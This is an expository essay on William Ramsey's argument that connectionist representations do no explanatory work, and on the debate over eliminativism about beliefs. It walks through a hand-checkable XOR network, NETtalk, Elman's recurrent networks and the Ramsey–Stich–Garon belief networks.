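# Do connectionist representations earn their explanatory keep? Ramsey's challenge and the replies to it

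## Networks, representations and explanations

Connectionism is an approach in cognitive science that models mental abilities, such as recognising a face or forming the past tense of a verb, with networks of simple connected units. Today most people call these systems artificial neural networks. The history in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* begins in 1943, when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts showed that units loosely modelled on neurons could carry out logical calculations. Interest declined after 1969 and returned in 1986, when David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their research group published two large volumes of connectionist methods and models.

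Researchers usually describe the inner states of a connectionist network as representations, saying for example that a unit represents a vowel or that a pattern of activity represents a chimpanzee. In 1997 the philosopher William Ramsey argued that such talk does no explanatory work. According to the paper's abstract on PhilArchive, connectionist accounts of cognition would lose nothing by giving it up. O'Brien and Opie (2005), in *How do connectionist networks compute?*, count Ramsey's doubt among the threats to connectionism as a theory of the mind. If there is "no computation without representation", as the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn held, then a network whose inner states represent nothing does not compute, and connectionism can hardly rival the view that the mind is a computer.

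### How a network computes

A feedforward network has a layer of input units, a layer of output units and usually one or more layers of hidden units in between. Signals travel in one direction only, from input to output. Each unit has an activation, which is a number, and each connection has a weight, also a number: positive if the sending unit excites the receiving one, negative if it inhibits it. To find the activation of a unit $j$, multiply each incoming activation $a_i$ by the weight $w_{ji}$ of its connection, add up the results, and add a constant $b_j$, the unit's bias:

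$$n_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\, a_i + b_j$$

Then put the total through an activation function $f$:

$$a_j = f(n_j)$$

The simplest activation function is a step, which gives 1 (the unit "fires") if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. The bias is then the firing threshold with its sign reversed, so a unit with a bias of −0.5 fires when its weighted inputs add up to more than 0.5. The network only repeats this calculation layer by layer, using each layer's activations as inputs to the next, until it reaches the output units.

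Training leaves this arithmetic alone and changes only the weights and biases. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, set out the method that made networks with hidden units practical. The trainer collects example inputs together with the output each one ought to produce, gives the network small random weights, and measures the total error

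$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c \sum_j (a_{j,c} - d_{j,c})^2$$

where $c$ runs over the examples, $j$ over the output units, and $d$ is the desired activation. A forward pass computes the activations. A backward pass starts at the output and uses the chain rule, layer by layer, to work out how a small change in each weight would affect $E$. Each weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the error, by $\Delta w = -\varepsilon\, \partial E/\partial w$, where $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the step. After hundreds or thousands of rounds the outputs are usually close to the desired ones. (The method needs a smooth activation function, commonly $f(n) = 1/(1+e^{-n})$, because a step function has no usable slope.)

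The trainer chooses the inputs and the desired outputs but not the activations of the hidden units, so nobody assigns a hidden unit its role. We therefore can't learn what a hidden unit stands for by asking the trainer, as we could ask a programmer about a variable in a hand-written program.

### Symbols, units and patterns

On the older, classical view of the mind, thinking is like a digital computer's processing of a symbolic language, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* summarizes it. A classical program stores separate symbols and applies rules that respond only to their form. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a rule takes any sentence of the form "p and q" and returns p, so "Fred likes broccoli and Sam likes cauliflower" yields "Fred likes broccoli". The representations in such a program are easy to locate. The sentence is stored at an address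 in memory, and an engineer can read, alter or delete it without changing the neighbouring sentences.

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) distinguished two schemes in *Distributed Representations*. In a local representation, one unit stands for one thing, so there is a chimpanzee unit and a gorilla unit. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units stands for each thing, and every unit takes part in the patterns for many things. Suppose a network with local units learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training strengthens the connections of the chimpanzee unit, and the network's output about gorillas stays the same unless somebody adds a further mechanism. With distributed patterns, the same training changes the connections of units that the gorilla pattern shares, so the output about gorillas changes too.

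Storage also works differently. In a distributed memory, as Hinton and colleagues describe it, a pattern exists only while it is active. The network can re-create the pattern from its weights, but each weight helps to store many patterns, so nobody can point to the place that holds a particular one.

Whether a representation is local or distributed also depends on which concepts are being considered. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto define distributed representation as a many-to-many relation between two sets of items, such as concepts and neurons. The same network may therefore count as local for one list of concepts and distributed for another.

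### Vehicle and content

The lines on a street map are about streets. Philosophers call the lines the vehicle and the streets the content, and *What the hell is a representation anyway* extends this distinction from brains and maps to AI systems. In a network, the candidate vehicles are single units, weights, or patterns of activity. A pattern of activity can be pictured as a point in activation space, which has one axis for each hidden unit. The content is whatever the vehicle is about, if it is about anything. Egan cautions in *How to Think about Mental Content* that talk of a symbol or a network node already abstracts a good deal from the physics.

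It is easy to confuse a representation with what it represents. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers who study the inner workings of trained networks use "feature" sometimes for a unit or a direction in activation space, and sometimes for the thing in the picture that activates it, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. By their own fairly demanding definition, a representation is an internal component whose function is to encode information about something outside the system and thereby drive appropriate behaviour.

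Much of machine learning uses a less demanding notion of representation. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, wrote that a network without hidden units has no internal representation, meaning that nothing in it recodes the input before the output. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, place this usage at the most permissive of three levels, where any state that carries information about something represents it. At this level, a hidden layer represents the input, and your heart rate represents your excitement. Stricter conceptions also consider whether the information bears on the system's goals, whether it is in a format that later stages could use, and whether they do use it.

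On the permissive conception, Ramsey's question is easy to answer, since the activity of hidden units clearly depends on the input. The question is interesting only when "representation" is supposed to mean more. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts the step from the technical usage to the philosophical one as legitimate, but holds that anyone who takes it must explain what the relation of representing consists in and what determines the content.

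### A network for two switches

A network small enough to check by hand illustrates the problem. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, one for each of two switches. Each input is 1 when its switch is on and 0 when it is off. The output unit should fire when exactly one switch is on, like a staircase light with a switch at each end of the stairs.

No network without hidden units can do this. A single output unit with weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and bias $b$ would have to fire when either switch alone is on, so $w_1 + b > 0$ and $w_2 + b > 0$. It would have to not fire when both switches are off, so $b \le 0$. Adding the first two conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$, so $w_1 + w_2 + b > -b \ge 0$. The unit would therefore also fire when both switches are on, which it must not do.

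Two hidden units are enough to compute exclusive-or (XOR). Hidden unit $h_1$ fires if $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 0.5, hidden unit $h_2$ fires if $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 1.5, and the output fires if $h_1 - h_2$ exceeds 0.5. This is the smallest case of a scheme that Rumelhart and colleagues drew from networks they had trained to tell whether the number of active inputs was odd or even.

| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | $x_1 + x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 - h_2$ | Output |
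|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| off | on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| on | off | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| on | on | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two middle rows map to the same point in activation space, so the four inputs give only three points, which makes the last step possible.

There are three ways to describe this network. A unit-level description gives only the arithmetic: six weights, three biases, a step function, and the resulting activations. It is complete in the sense that it is enough to predict the output for every input.

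A more abstract, algorithmic description is that the network adds the inputs, compares the total with a low and a high cut-off, and turns the output on if the total is above the low cut-off but not above the high one. Leaving out the exact numbers makes the description more general, since it fits equally well whether the low cut-off is 0.2 or 0.9 and the high one 1.1 or 1.8. It also distinguishes networks that produce the same outputs by different steps. One network that Rumelhart and colleagues trained on the same task, in 558 passes through the four inputs, had a single hidden unit that fired when both inputs were off and then shut the output off. When both inputs were on, direct connections from the inputs shut the output off.

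A representational description labels hidden unit $h_1$ as representing that at least one switch is on and $h_2$ as representing that both are on. The output unit fires when the first condition holds and the second does not. $h_1$ and $h_2$ look like local representations, but no single hidden unit corresponds to "exactly one switch is on". That condition corresponds to a pattern in which $h_1$ is active and $h_2$ is not, and $h_1$ is also active when both switches are on. The network's representation of that condition is therefore distributed.

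The labels relate the network to the switches. If the two inputs came from a pair of door sensors instead, the arithmetic and the algorithm would stay the same, but every label would have to change. The labels also make room for mistakes. Suppose the wire from the first switch is cut and both switches are on. Then $x_1$ is 0, the total is 1, $h_2$ does not fire and the output does. The arithmetic is correct, so only someone who takes $h_2$ to be about the switches can call its inactivity an error.

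A sceptic can answer both points without using the word "represents". Anybody who knows the wiring can work out that $h_1$ fires exactly when at least one switch is on, and that a broken wire upsets this. These are facts about causes and correlations. Showing that the hidden units affect the result doesn't help either, because the unit-level description already covers that. For example, if the connection from $h_2$ to the output is removed, the output fires when both switches are on. Saying that $h_1$ *represents* that a switch is on means more than that it fires when one is on, but it is surprisingly hard to say what more it means.

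### What counts as an algorithm

The question of whether representations add anything to an algorithm is ambiguous, and the ambiguity goes back to the vision scientist David Marr. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) held that one has to understand an information-processing device at three levels, using a supermarket cash register as his example. The top level concerns what the device computes and why. A cash register adds because the rules shoppers expect a bill to obey are the rules of addition, such as that returning an item cancels its price and that the order of the goods makes no difference. The middle level concerns how the device does this, for instance by writing prices in Arabic numerals, adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the physical machinery.

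Marr deliberately pairs the two terms in his name for the middle level, "representation and algorithm", because the choice of notation affects which procedures are practical. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals and 100101 in binary. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten, while binary makes it easy to see whether it is a power of two. An algorithm in this sense works on symbols that stand for things, so representations are already part of any account of the algorithm, just as digits are already part of long multiplication.

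Marr had not always drawn the line there. The summary of *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) lists four levels and describes the second by its algorithms alone. For trained networks, Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, split the middle level into research on what a model represents and research on what operations it performs, but they still describe the operations as operations over representations. They also note that without some interpretation, Marr's middle level applies to a trained network only in a trivial and uninformative way, with the activations as the representations and the forward pass as the algorithm.

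The same words can describe two different comparisons. The first is between the bare arithmetic and a more abstract account of the processing. The abstract account is often better, and with a large network it may be the only one a person can follow. But this doesn't show that representations add to the explanation, because "above the low cut-off but not above the high one" is abstract and doesn't mention a switch. The second comparison is between an account of the processing, at whatever level of abstraction suits it, and the same account with the added claim that the inner states are about something.

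Ramsey's question concerns the second comparison. He argued in 1997 that connectionist accounts would survive intact if people stopped *viewing* the weights and hidden units as representations, with the processing itself unchanged. The issue is whether the accounts would lose anything, not whether one can avoid the word "representation", since one always can. Tonneau, reviewing Ramsey's later book on representation, observes that a purely physical description of a cognitive system is always available, and that with loose enough standards one could describe anything as representing. For the two-switch network, the choice is between the descriptions "the total exceeds 0.5" and "at least one switch is on", with the same wiring and outputs either way.

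## Hidden units as representations, 1986 to 1995

In the late 1980s modellers had two reasons for calling hidden-unit activity a representation. The first was that hidden units recode the input. The second was that the recoded patterns often fell into groups linguists would recognise, such as vowels and consonants or nouns and verbs, although nobody had assigned the hidden units to those groups.

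### NETtalk

In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) described NETtalk, a family of networks that turn English spelling into speech sounds. Text moves through a window seven letters wide. Each position in the window has 29 input units, one for each letter and three for punctuation and word boundaries, for a total of 203. In the standard version, these feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units that stand for features of speech such as voicing, vowel height and stress. The network is trained to produce the sound of the middle letter. The other six letters supply context, which is needed because the same English letter can have different sounds, like the "a" in "gave" and "have".

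On the 1,000 most common English words, a network without hidden units levelled off at 82% of sounds correct, while one with 120 hidden units reached 98%. The larger network also got 77% of the sounds right in a dictionary of 20,012 words, most of which were new to it, so its hidden units were clearly contributing more than a memorised list.

To find out what, Sejnowski and Rosenberg first looked at the hidden units of a standard network one at a time. A few had an obvious role, such as a unit that responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities at once. For any given input about a fifth of the units were highly active. So they turned to patterns. For each pairing of a letter with a sound, such as "c" with the sound /k/, they averaged the activity of all 80 hidden units over every case of that pairing in the training words. This gave 79 points in an activation space with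 80 axes. The distance between two points $u$ and $v$ is the ordinary one:

$$d(u,v) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{80} (u_i - v_i)^2}$$

Cluster analysis then builds a tree from the distances. It joins the two nearest points into a group, then the next nearest points or groups, until all the points are in one group. The deepest split in NETtalk's tree separated all the vowels from all the consonants. Within the vowels, pairings with the same letter clustered together, while the consonants clustered more by similarity of sound.

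The split between vowels and consonants is perhaps less striking than it looks, because the experimenters' output code describes vowels mostly by height and consonants mostly by features such as "stop" or "nasal". A network that produces the right outputs has to treat the two differently somewhere. Repeating the exercise on three networks that started from different random weights gave a more interesting result. After training, their weights were completely different, and nobody could match a unit in one with a unit of the same function in another. Yet the three trees had the same hierarchy, apart from some details. Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded that anyone seeking what such networks have in common should look at groups of units rather than single units or connections.

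### Elman's recurrent networks

The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman applied the same technique to sentences. A sentence arrives one word at a time, so the network needs some memory of earlier words. In the design that Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, introduced, the network copies its hidden activations at each step into a set of context units, and these feed back into the hidden units together with the next word:

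$$h_t = f(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current input, $h_t$ the hidden activations, $W$ and $U$ the weights from the input and context units, and $b$ the biases. The network's only task was to predict the next word.

For the main experiment, a program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29. Each word activated its own input unit, so the codes did not reflect that "cat" is more like "mouse" than "smash". The network had 150 hidden units and went through the word sequence six times. It could not predict every word, since several words can follow "woman smash", so Elman compared its outputs with how often each word actually came next. The average cosine between the two was 0.916, where 1 would mean the same proportions throughout.

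The hidden activity again formed a tree, with nouns and verbs as its main branches. The verbs divided by whether they take an object. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, and then into humans, large animals, small animals, food and breakable things. Elman cautioned that the network had no access to what the categories are about. The psychologist James McClelland compared its task to learning a language by listening to the radio.

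Tony Plate pointed out a problem with the method, which Elman reported in a footnote. A hidden pattern depends on the preceding words as well as the current one, and words of the same class follow similar words. Averaging a word's patterns over all its contexts could therefore produce neat classes even in a network that had learned nothing. Clustering the patterns from individual occurrences of each word, without averaging, avoids this problem.

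Plate's warning is also relevant to the best-known follow-up. Elman replaced "man" everywhere with a new word, "zog", whose input code the network had never received, and ran the new sentences through it with learning switched off. In the tree, "zog" stood in the same relation to the other words as "man" had. Training had never changed the weights from the input unit for "zog", so the resemblance must have come from the surrounding words. Elman welcomed this result and took it to mean that context is part of how the network represents a word, but it also shows how much of a cluster can come from context alone.

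Cluster analysis soon became routine. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a network of Elman's type on strings from a small artificial grammar. They found that its hidden patterns carried information about the whole path the string had taken so far, to the extent that this mattered for predicting the next element. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, noted that the earlier cluster trees show fixed categories such as "noun" but not roles such as subject, which a word can have in one sentence and not in the next. He turned to sentences with relative clauses and used other methods of analysis. Throughout this work, modellers continued to describe hidden patterns as representing whatever distinctions they could find in them.

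### What everyday psychology says about beliefs

It was less clear where a network would store a belief, such as the belief that dogs have fur, than where it would represent a category such as vowel or noun. Smolensky (1988) had proposed in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* that the numbers in a connectionist network correspond to features finer-grained than the concepts people consciously use. Stich replied in *From connectionism to eliminativism* that if Smolensky's project succeeded, the consequences might be much more revolutionary than Smolensky suggested.

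Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued in detail that if connectionist models of a certain kind turn out to be the right account of human memory, then eliminativism about beliefs is right too. Eliminativism about beliefs is the view that there are none, just as there are no witches. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. Ramsey, Stich and Garon took no position on whether the models are right, and they expected some critics to treat the argument as a reason to reject connectionism.

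A theory can be badly wrong about things that exist. Copernicus showed that Ptolemy was wrong about the planets, not that the planets were unreal. Caloric, the fluid that heat was once thought to consist of, is considered unreal because nothing in the later theory of heat resembles it enough to count as the same thing. To put beliefs in the same category as caloric, Ramsey and colleagues needed to show that connectionist models contain nothing enough like a belief to count as one. They admitted that how much resemblance is enough is a judgement call.

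According to their principle of propositional modularity, everyday psychology treats beliefs as functionally discrete, semantically interpretable states that help to cause other beliefs and behaviour. "Functionally discrete" means that a person can gain or lose one belief while the others stay as they are. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. "Semantically interpretable" means that beliefs have contents, and that everyday generalisations depend on those contents. For example, people who see a dog nearby usually come to believe that there is a dog nearby.

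Most of the argument depends on a consequence of the causal part. Inspector Clouseau has heard the butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. Either belief is enough for him to conclude that the butler is lying. In everyday psychology, we assume that there is a fact about whether Clouseau used one belief, the other or both, and that one of them may have played no part in his reasoning.

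Older models of memory fit this picture easily. A semantic network is a diagram of labelled nodes and links in which each remembered proposition has its own node. A modeller can delete one proposition's node without changing the rest, or check whether a search through memory reached that node.

The argument covers only connectionist models that meet certain conditions. The network must spread information widely over its weights and biases, and its individual hidden units must have no natural interpretation as symbols. The modeller must also offer the network as a theory of thinking itself. If it is only a theory of how the brain implements a more traditional symbol system, those symbols could still be the beliefs.

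### Networks A and B

As an example, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to judge sixteen propositions true or false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. The first eight input units coded the subject of the proposition, with 11000011 for dogs, 11001100 for cats and 11110000 for fish. The other eight coded the predicate. Training by back-propagation stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. Network B had the same design and was trained on the same propositions plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs".

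| Predicate | Code (units 9 to 16) | Dogs | Cats | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| have fur | 00001111 | true | true | – |
| have paws | 00110011 | true | true | – |
| have fleas | 00111111 | true | true | false |
| have legs | 00111100 | true | – | false |
| have scales | 00110000 | false | – | true |
| have fins | 00001100 | false | false | true |
| have gills | 00000011 | – | false | true |
| have eggs (Network B only) | 11001000 | – | – | true |

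A dash marks a combination that was not in the training set.

The first argument is that no part of Network A stores any one proposition. Every answer draws on many weights and biases and on the hidden units together, and each weight helps with many answers. For example, the codes for all three subjects switch on the first two input units, so the weights leading from those units enter into every answer. Ramsey and colleagues held that when the network judges that dogs have fur, it makes no sense to ask whether its stored information about cats' paws played a causal role. In everyday psychology, the corresponding question about Clouseau has an answer. If human memory works like Network A, then nothing in it behaves as a belief is supposed to.

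The second argument compares the two networks. Both store the information that dogs have fur, as would any number of others trained on a few more or fewer propositions. Adding one proposition changed many of the weights, and the changes did not correspond to it in any systematic way. In everyday psychology, people who believe that dogs have fur form a real kind, which supports lawlike generalisations. According to Ramsey and colleagues, the networks that store this information share no feature describable in connectionist theory that would support such generalisations. They called these networks a "chaotically disjunctive set" and credited the philosopher Jerry Fodor with this way of putting the point.

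### Their answers to objections

Critics complained that the networks were toys and doubted that such models could grow to hold thousands of propositions or infer anything new. People can also learn where the car keys are from a single sentence, whereas Network A has to be retrained to add one more fact. Ramsey and colleagues had a partial answer on inference. Network A had not been trained on "Cats have legs" or "Cats have scales", yet it classified the first as true and the second as false. Their main answer was that the thesis is conditional, so showing that such models are wrong about human memory would not refute it. That is correct, but the thesis matters less if the models are wrong.

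Other critics suggested that each proposition might have its own place in the network, though not an obvious one. A word processor may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knows the system can still erase only that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out such a hidden scheme and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to the critics to show that one was likely.

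The most natural candidate for a belief in the network is the pattern of hidden activity. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, which define one point in activation space. Ramsey and colleagues replied that activation patterns are too short-lived to be beliefs. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, along with many other things you rarely think about. A network has at most one pattern of activity at a time, and it has the pattern for "Dogs have fur" only while that proposition is at its input.

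The philosophers Ned Block and Frank Jackson came close to a repair by suggesting that the belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern. Network A is always disposed to produce that pattern when it receives "Dogs have fur", just as a sugar cube is soluble even when it is dry. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that these dispositions last. But the dispositions all rest on the same weights, so they cannot act separately. Nothing in the network would correspond to the train belief having an effect while the hotel belief has none. I think this is the best of their replies, because they can grant the critic a lasting state for each belief and still argue that the causal part of propositional modularity is missing.

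### Replies about belief

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, read the argument as assuming that if the units and connections encoding one representation are causally active, every other representation encoded in them is active too. They offered a network as a counterexample to this assumption. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, describes it as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation. Ramsey replied, also in 1994, that some parts of Forster and Saidel's model act separately and others are truly distributed, but none meets both conditions.

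The network for two switches illustrates the first half of that answer. The connection from $h_2$ to the output matters only when both switches are on, so one piece of the network's "knowledge" does have its own location. But that piece is stored in a single connection rather than distributed across many.

Network B has a similar weakness. According to the table, input units 9 and 10 are on for "Fish have eggs" and for nothing else in the training set. By resetting the eight weights from these units, one can give the hidden units exactly the activations they have for "Fish have legs", which the network judges false. It will then also judge "Fish have eggs" false, and its answers to the other sixteen propositions will not change. So the one proposition that was supposed to show how thoroughly the storage is mixed can be removed separately. This doesn't refute the general argument, because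 a code for "eggs" that used only the other input units would prevent such a change, and because the eight weights belong to the predicate, so changing them would also affect the network's answers about dogs and eggs. But it does show that one has to check how far a given network mixes its storage, since the training method doesn't guarantee mixing.

On the second argument, about common features, Ramsey was more inclined to agree with Forster and Saidel, and he offered a revised version. The NETtalk results suggest one reason to agree. Sejnowski and Rosenberg's three networks would look like a chaotic set to anyone comparing their weights, but they shared a hierarchy of clusters, and connectionist theory can certainly describe an arrangement of points in activation space. Ramsey and colleagues compared the weights and biases of Networks A and B but reported no cluster analysis of either.

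The philosopher Andy Clark used clusters differently. Paul Churchland had written that neuroscience is unlikely to find anything that "answers to" individual beliefs, and inferred that folk psychology is false. In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark asked what would be missing if a network had a distinct region of activation space for the fact that a mouse is eating sesame seeds. The region seems to answer to the belief well enough, even though it looks nothing like a sentence. The 1990 point about time still applies, since a network is in a region only while it is active there. Clark also doubted that single networks have regions for such everyday contents. In Clark's view, a belief is a fact about a whole person's skills, which may rest on many networks doing unfamiliar parts of the job.

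If beliefs have no separate location, we need another way to tell which of them caused an action. Clark proposed that a belief was a cause if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing that there had been a crash, but would have dialled without believing that cats have fur. Stich replied in *Do True Believers Exist?* by returning to the Clouseau example. Suppose that the train belief caused Clouseau's conclusion, but that without it he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. The train belief would then fail Clark's test even though it was the cause.

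This kind of test has trouble with backup causes wherever it is used, so the example isn't a particular problem for networks. But people usually settle such cases by looking at the mechanism to see which cause was operating, and Clark's test was meant to make that unnecessary. I think Stich had the better argument on this point.

In the same reply, Stich backed away from the 1990 conclusion. Showing that folk psychology is false does not show that there are no beliefs. Whether "belief" still refers to something when much of what people say about beliefs is wrong also depends on a theory of reference, an account of what makes a word pick out a thing. Stich had come to think that there is no correct theory of reference for such cases, and that eliminativism is therefore probably neither true nor false.

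Egan argued that the conclusion would not follow in any case. In her reconstruction, Ramsey, Stich and Garon start from the premise that a network like A has no discrete part for each proposition, and infer that the representation of a particular proposition plays no causal role in the network's behavior. That follows only if a representation must be a discrete part to have effects. They gave no argument for this, and researchers who work with distributed representations do not treat those representations as having no effects.

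Even if the inference were sound, Egan argues, a belief could be discrete and effective in the terms of everyday psychology while the structure that realises it is an arbitrary jumble in the terms of connectionist theory. She compares beliefs with the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Molecular geneticists say that the gene causes the disease. The chemical structure that realises the gene probably has no special significance in biochemistry, but nobody concludes from this that the gene does nothing. Propositional modularity is a claim about beliefs as everyday psychology describes them, and in her view it implies nothing about how the underlying machinery is organised.

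The gene example shows that something can be a cause even if its basis is untidy. It helps less with a shared basis, because the genes for two different conditions are different stretches of DNA, whereas all the beliefs of Network A rest on the same weights. Haybron (2000), in *The causal and explanatory role of information stored in connectionist networks*, likewise traced any problem with explaining what a network does by a particular stored item to storing many items on top of one another, not to spreading each item out. A belief spread over a thousand weights of its own could still be lost or used separately. So Egan is right that the 1990 argument has a gap, but anyone who wants to say that Clouseau's train belief is active while his hotel belief is inactive still has to explain what that difference consists in.

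Much of this debate depends on what everyday psychology is committed to. In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of a book by Clark, Stich (1994) complained that almost everyone in the debate, Stich included, had tried to settle that question by armchair reflection. Stich argued that only empirical work on what people think about beliefs could settle it.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon accepted that networks represent. They wrote that the information in Network A is "stored holistically", that any given weight helps to encode many propositions, and that both networks "represent" the information that dogs have fur. They denied only that the information comes in separate pieces, one for each belief. By 1994 Stich wanted a fuller account of how a pattern of hidden activity could represent what the network has learned to recognise. He asked at what point in training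 it begins to do so, whether it represents better as the error falls, and when, if ever, it misrepresents. Connectionists had hardly discussed such questions. Stich mentioned a forthcoming paper in which Ramsey suggested that this was because the notion of representation plays no real explanatory role in their theories, but Stich did not know whether Ramsey was right.

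## Ramsey's 1997 argument

In *Do Connectionist Representations Earn Their Explanatory Keep?*, Ramsey (1997) developed the doubt that Stich had mentioned. Modellers described the hidden units and weights of a connectionist network as representations. Ramsey argued that their standard reasons for doing so do not yield a notion of representation that is useful for explanation.

Ramsey had held this doubt for about ten years by 1997. Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, recalls being a graduate student in San Diego in the mid-1980s, when researchers there were developing many of the new models. Ramsey kept asking how the units or connections were supposed to function as representations, and usually got a shrug and the reply "what else could they be doing?" Anyone who denied that they were representations was expected to make the case. The 1997 paper instead puts the burden of proof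 on those who claim that they are.

Set out in steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A theory gains something from calling part of a network a representation only if this helps to explain what the network does.
2. The usual reasons for calling the weights representations do not show that it helps.
3. The usual reasons for calling the hidden units representations do not show it either.
4. Nobody has a better reason.
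5. So, as Ramsey concluded, nothing "would be lost from connectionist accounts of cognitive processes" if people stopped viewing the weights and hidden units as internal representations.

Without step 4, Ramsey would have shown only that modellers had defended their vocabulary badly. For the weights, he supports this step by surveying the options and concluding that "there doesn't appear to be any other level of understanding" that calls for viewing them as representations. That is a reasonable way to argue, but one good reason that the survey missed would defeat it.

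### Not needed, not useful, not there

"Connectionist representations do no explanatory work" can mean at least three things.

It can mean that nobody has to describe a network in representational terms, but this is true of any physical system, even one that contains representations.

It can also mean that the representational description brings no benefit. Describing a stomach as a digestive organ is optional too, but describing it only as molecules leaves out something that biologists know. Ramsey claims that nothing is lost when a network is described without representations.

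It can also mean that the weights and hidden units *are not* representations. This is a claim about what the network contains, and it doesn't follow from the lack of explanatory benefit. Suppose somebody props a door open with a heavy brass "EXIT" sign. The sign is clearly a representation, but the door stays open because the sign is heavy, and its meaning plays no part in the explanation.

The 1997 paper defends the claim about benefit. Ramsey says so in *Demands on a representational theory*, the first chapter of the 2007 book, recalling that the paper looked only at explanatory work and set aside whether the states really were representations. Ramsey came to regard that choice as a mistake. The 1997 wording is sometimes less careful. The sentence about other levels of understanding asks for something that "requires us" to view the weights as representations, which sounds like the claim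 about need. *The explanatory need for mental representations in cognitive science* (Von Eckardt 2003) takes up the argument in terms of need, and distinguishes what a merely possible explanation needs from what the true one needs. The claim about benefit is the one worth testing, because the claim about need is trivially true.

### The weights

Modellers say that a network's weights hold its long-term knowledge. Ramsey therefore compared the weights with the explicit rules that some classical programs store, since those rules also hold long-term knowledge.

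A program that pronounces English by rule might have a line that gives "c" the sound /s/ before "e", "i" or "y". The program uses this line for the "c" in "city" but never for "dog", so deleting it would make the program mispronounce "city" and leave "dog" unaffected. We can explain why the program produced an /s/ by citing the line it used and what that line means.

In a passage that O'Brien and Opie quote at length, Ramsey says that classical models typically have causally distinct structures that encode commands for specific stages of the computation. A trained network has no such structures. Ramsey grants that some weights may contribute more than others to a given episode of processing, but nobody can say that a particular weight encodes a particular command or governs a particular step, because "all the system's know-how is superimposed on all the weights". When NETtalk, the network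 that turns spelling into speech sounds, pronounces "city", activity passes through many of the same weights as when it pronounces "dog".

It made sense to call the line about "c" in the rule-based program a representation because the line has its own content and its own effect, and the two match, since the program does what the line specifies at that step. Mentioning the content is therefore informative. By contrast, the content of a single NETtalk weight could only be stated as a list of its small effects on one unit's activation across thousands of words, and anyone who knows the weight's size and position already has that list. Calling the weight a representation does not identify a step it is responsible for, because there is no such step.

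In 1990 Ramsey, Stich and Garon still accepted that the weights encode information. By 1997 Ramsey no longer accepted that describing them this way explains anything.

Ramsey also rejects the fallback claim that NETtalk's weights *together* represent how to pronounce English, even if no single weight represents anything. His fuller answer is in *Tacit representation and its problems* (Ramsey 2007), part of a book that reuses arguments from the 1997 paper. He calls this the tacit notion of representation, on which people credit a system with knowledge because of what the whole of it is disposed to do. He thinks they confuse a disposition with a representation. A bridge's ability to carry ten tonnes rests on all its girders at once, but we don't say that the girders represent ten tonnes. In the same way, saying that the weights represent how to pronounce English just repeats that the network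 can pronounce English, which is what we wanted to explain.

This is a convincing answer to the retreat. The comparison with rules is less convincing, because it makes giving commands the test of whether something is a representation. A street map contains no commands and governs no particular step of a journey, but it is still a representation that people use to get around. So even if no weight encodes a command, weights might encode facts about the things the network deals with.

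### The hidden units

The superposition argument does not apply to hidden units, because a hidden layer takes on a definite pattern of activity for each input. A few single units are also easy to label, such as the one in NETtalk that responded only to vowels. Modellers called this activity a representation for three reasons: it responds to features of the input, falls into sensible clusters, and contributes to the solution. Ramsey judged these standard reasons inadequate in 1997, but his clearest explanation is again the later one, in *Representation Reconsidered*.

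There, Ramsey considers structures that theorists call representations because they respond faithfully to certain stimuli and then influence other states. Ramsey denies that this is a representational role and calls such structures "relay circuits or causal mediators". This answers two of the reasons together. A doorbell's wire carries current when, and only when, somebody presses the button, and the current helps ring the bell. But saying that the wire represents a visitor doesn't help explain how the doorbell works. Ramsey doesn't object to theories that posit relays, only to describing the relays as representations.

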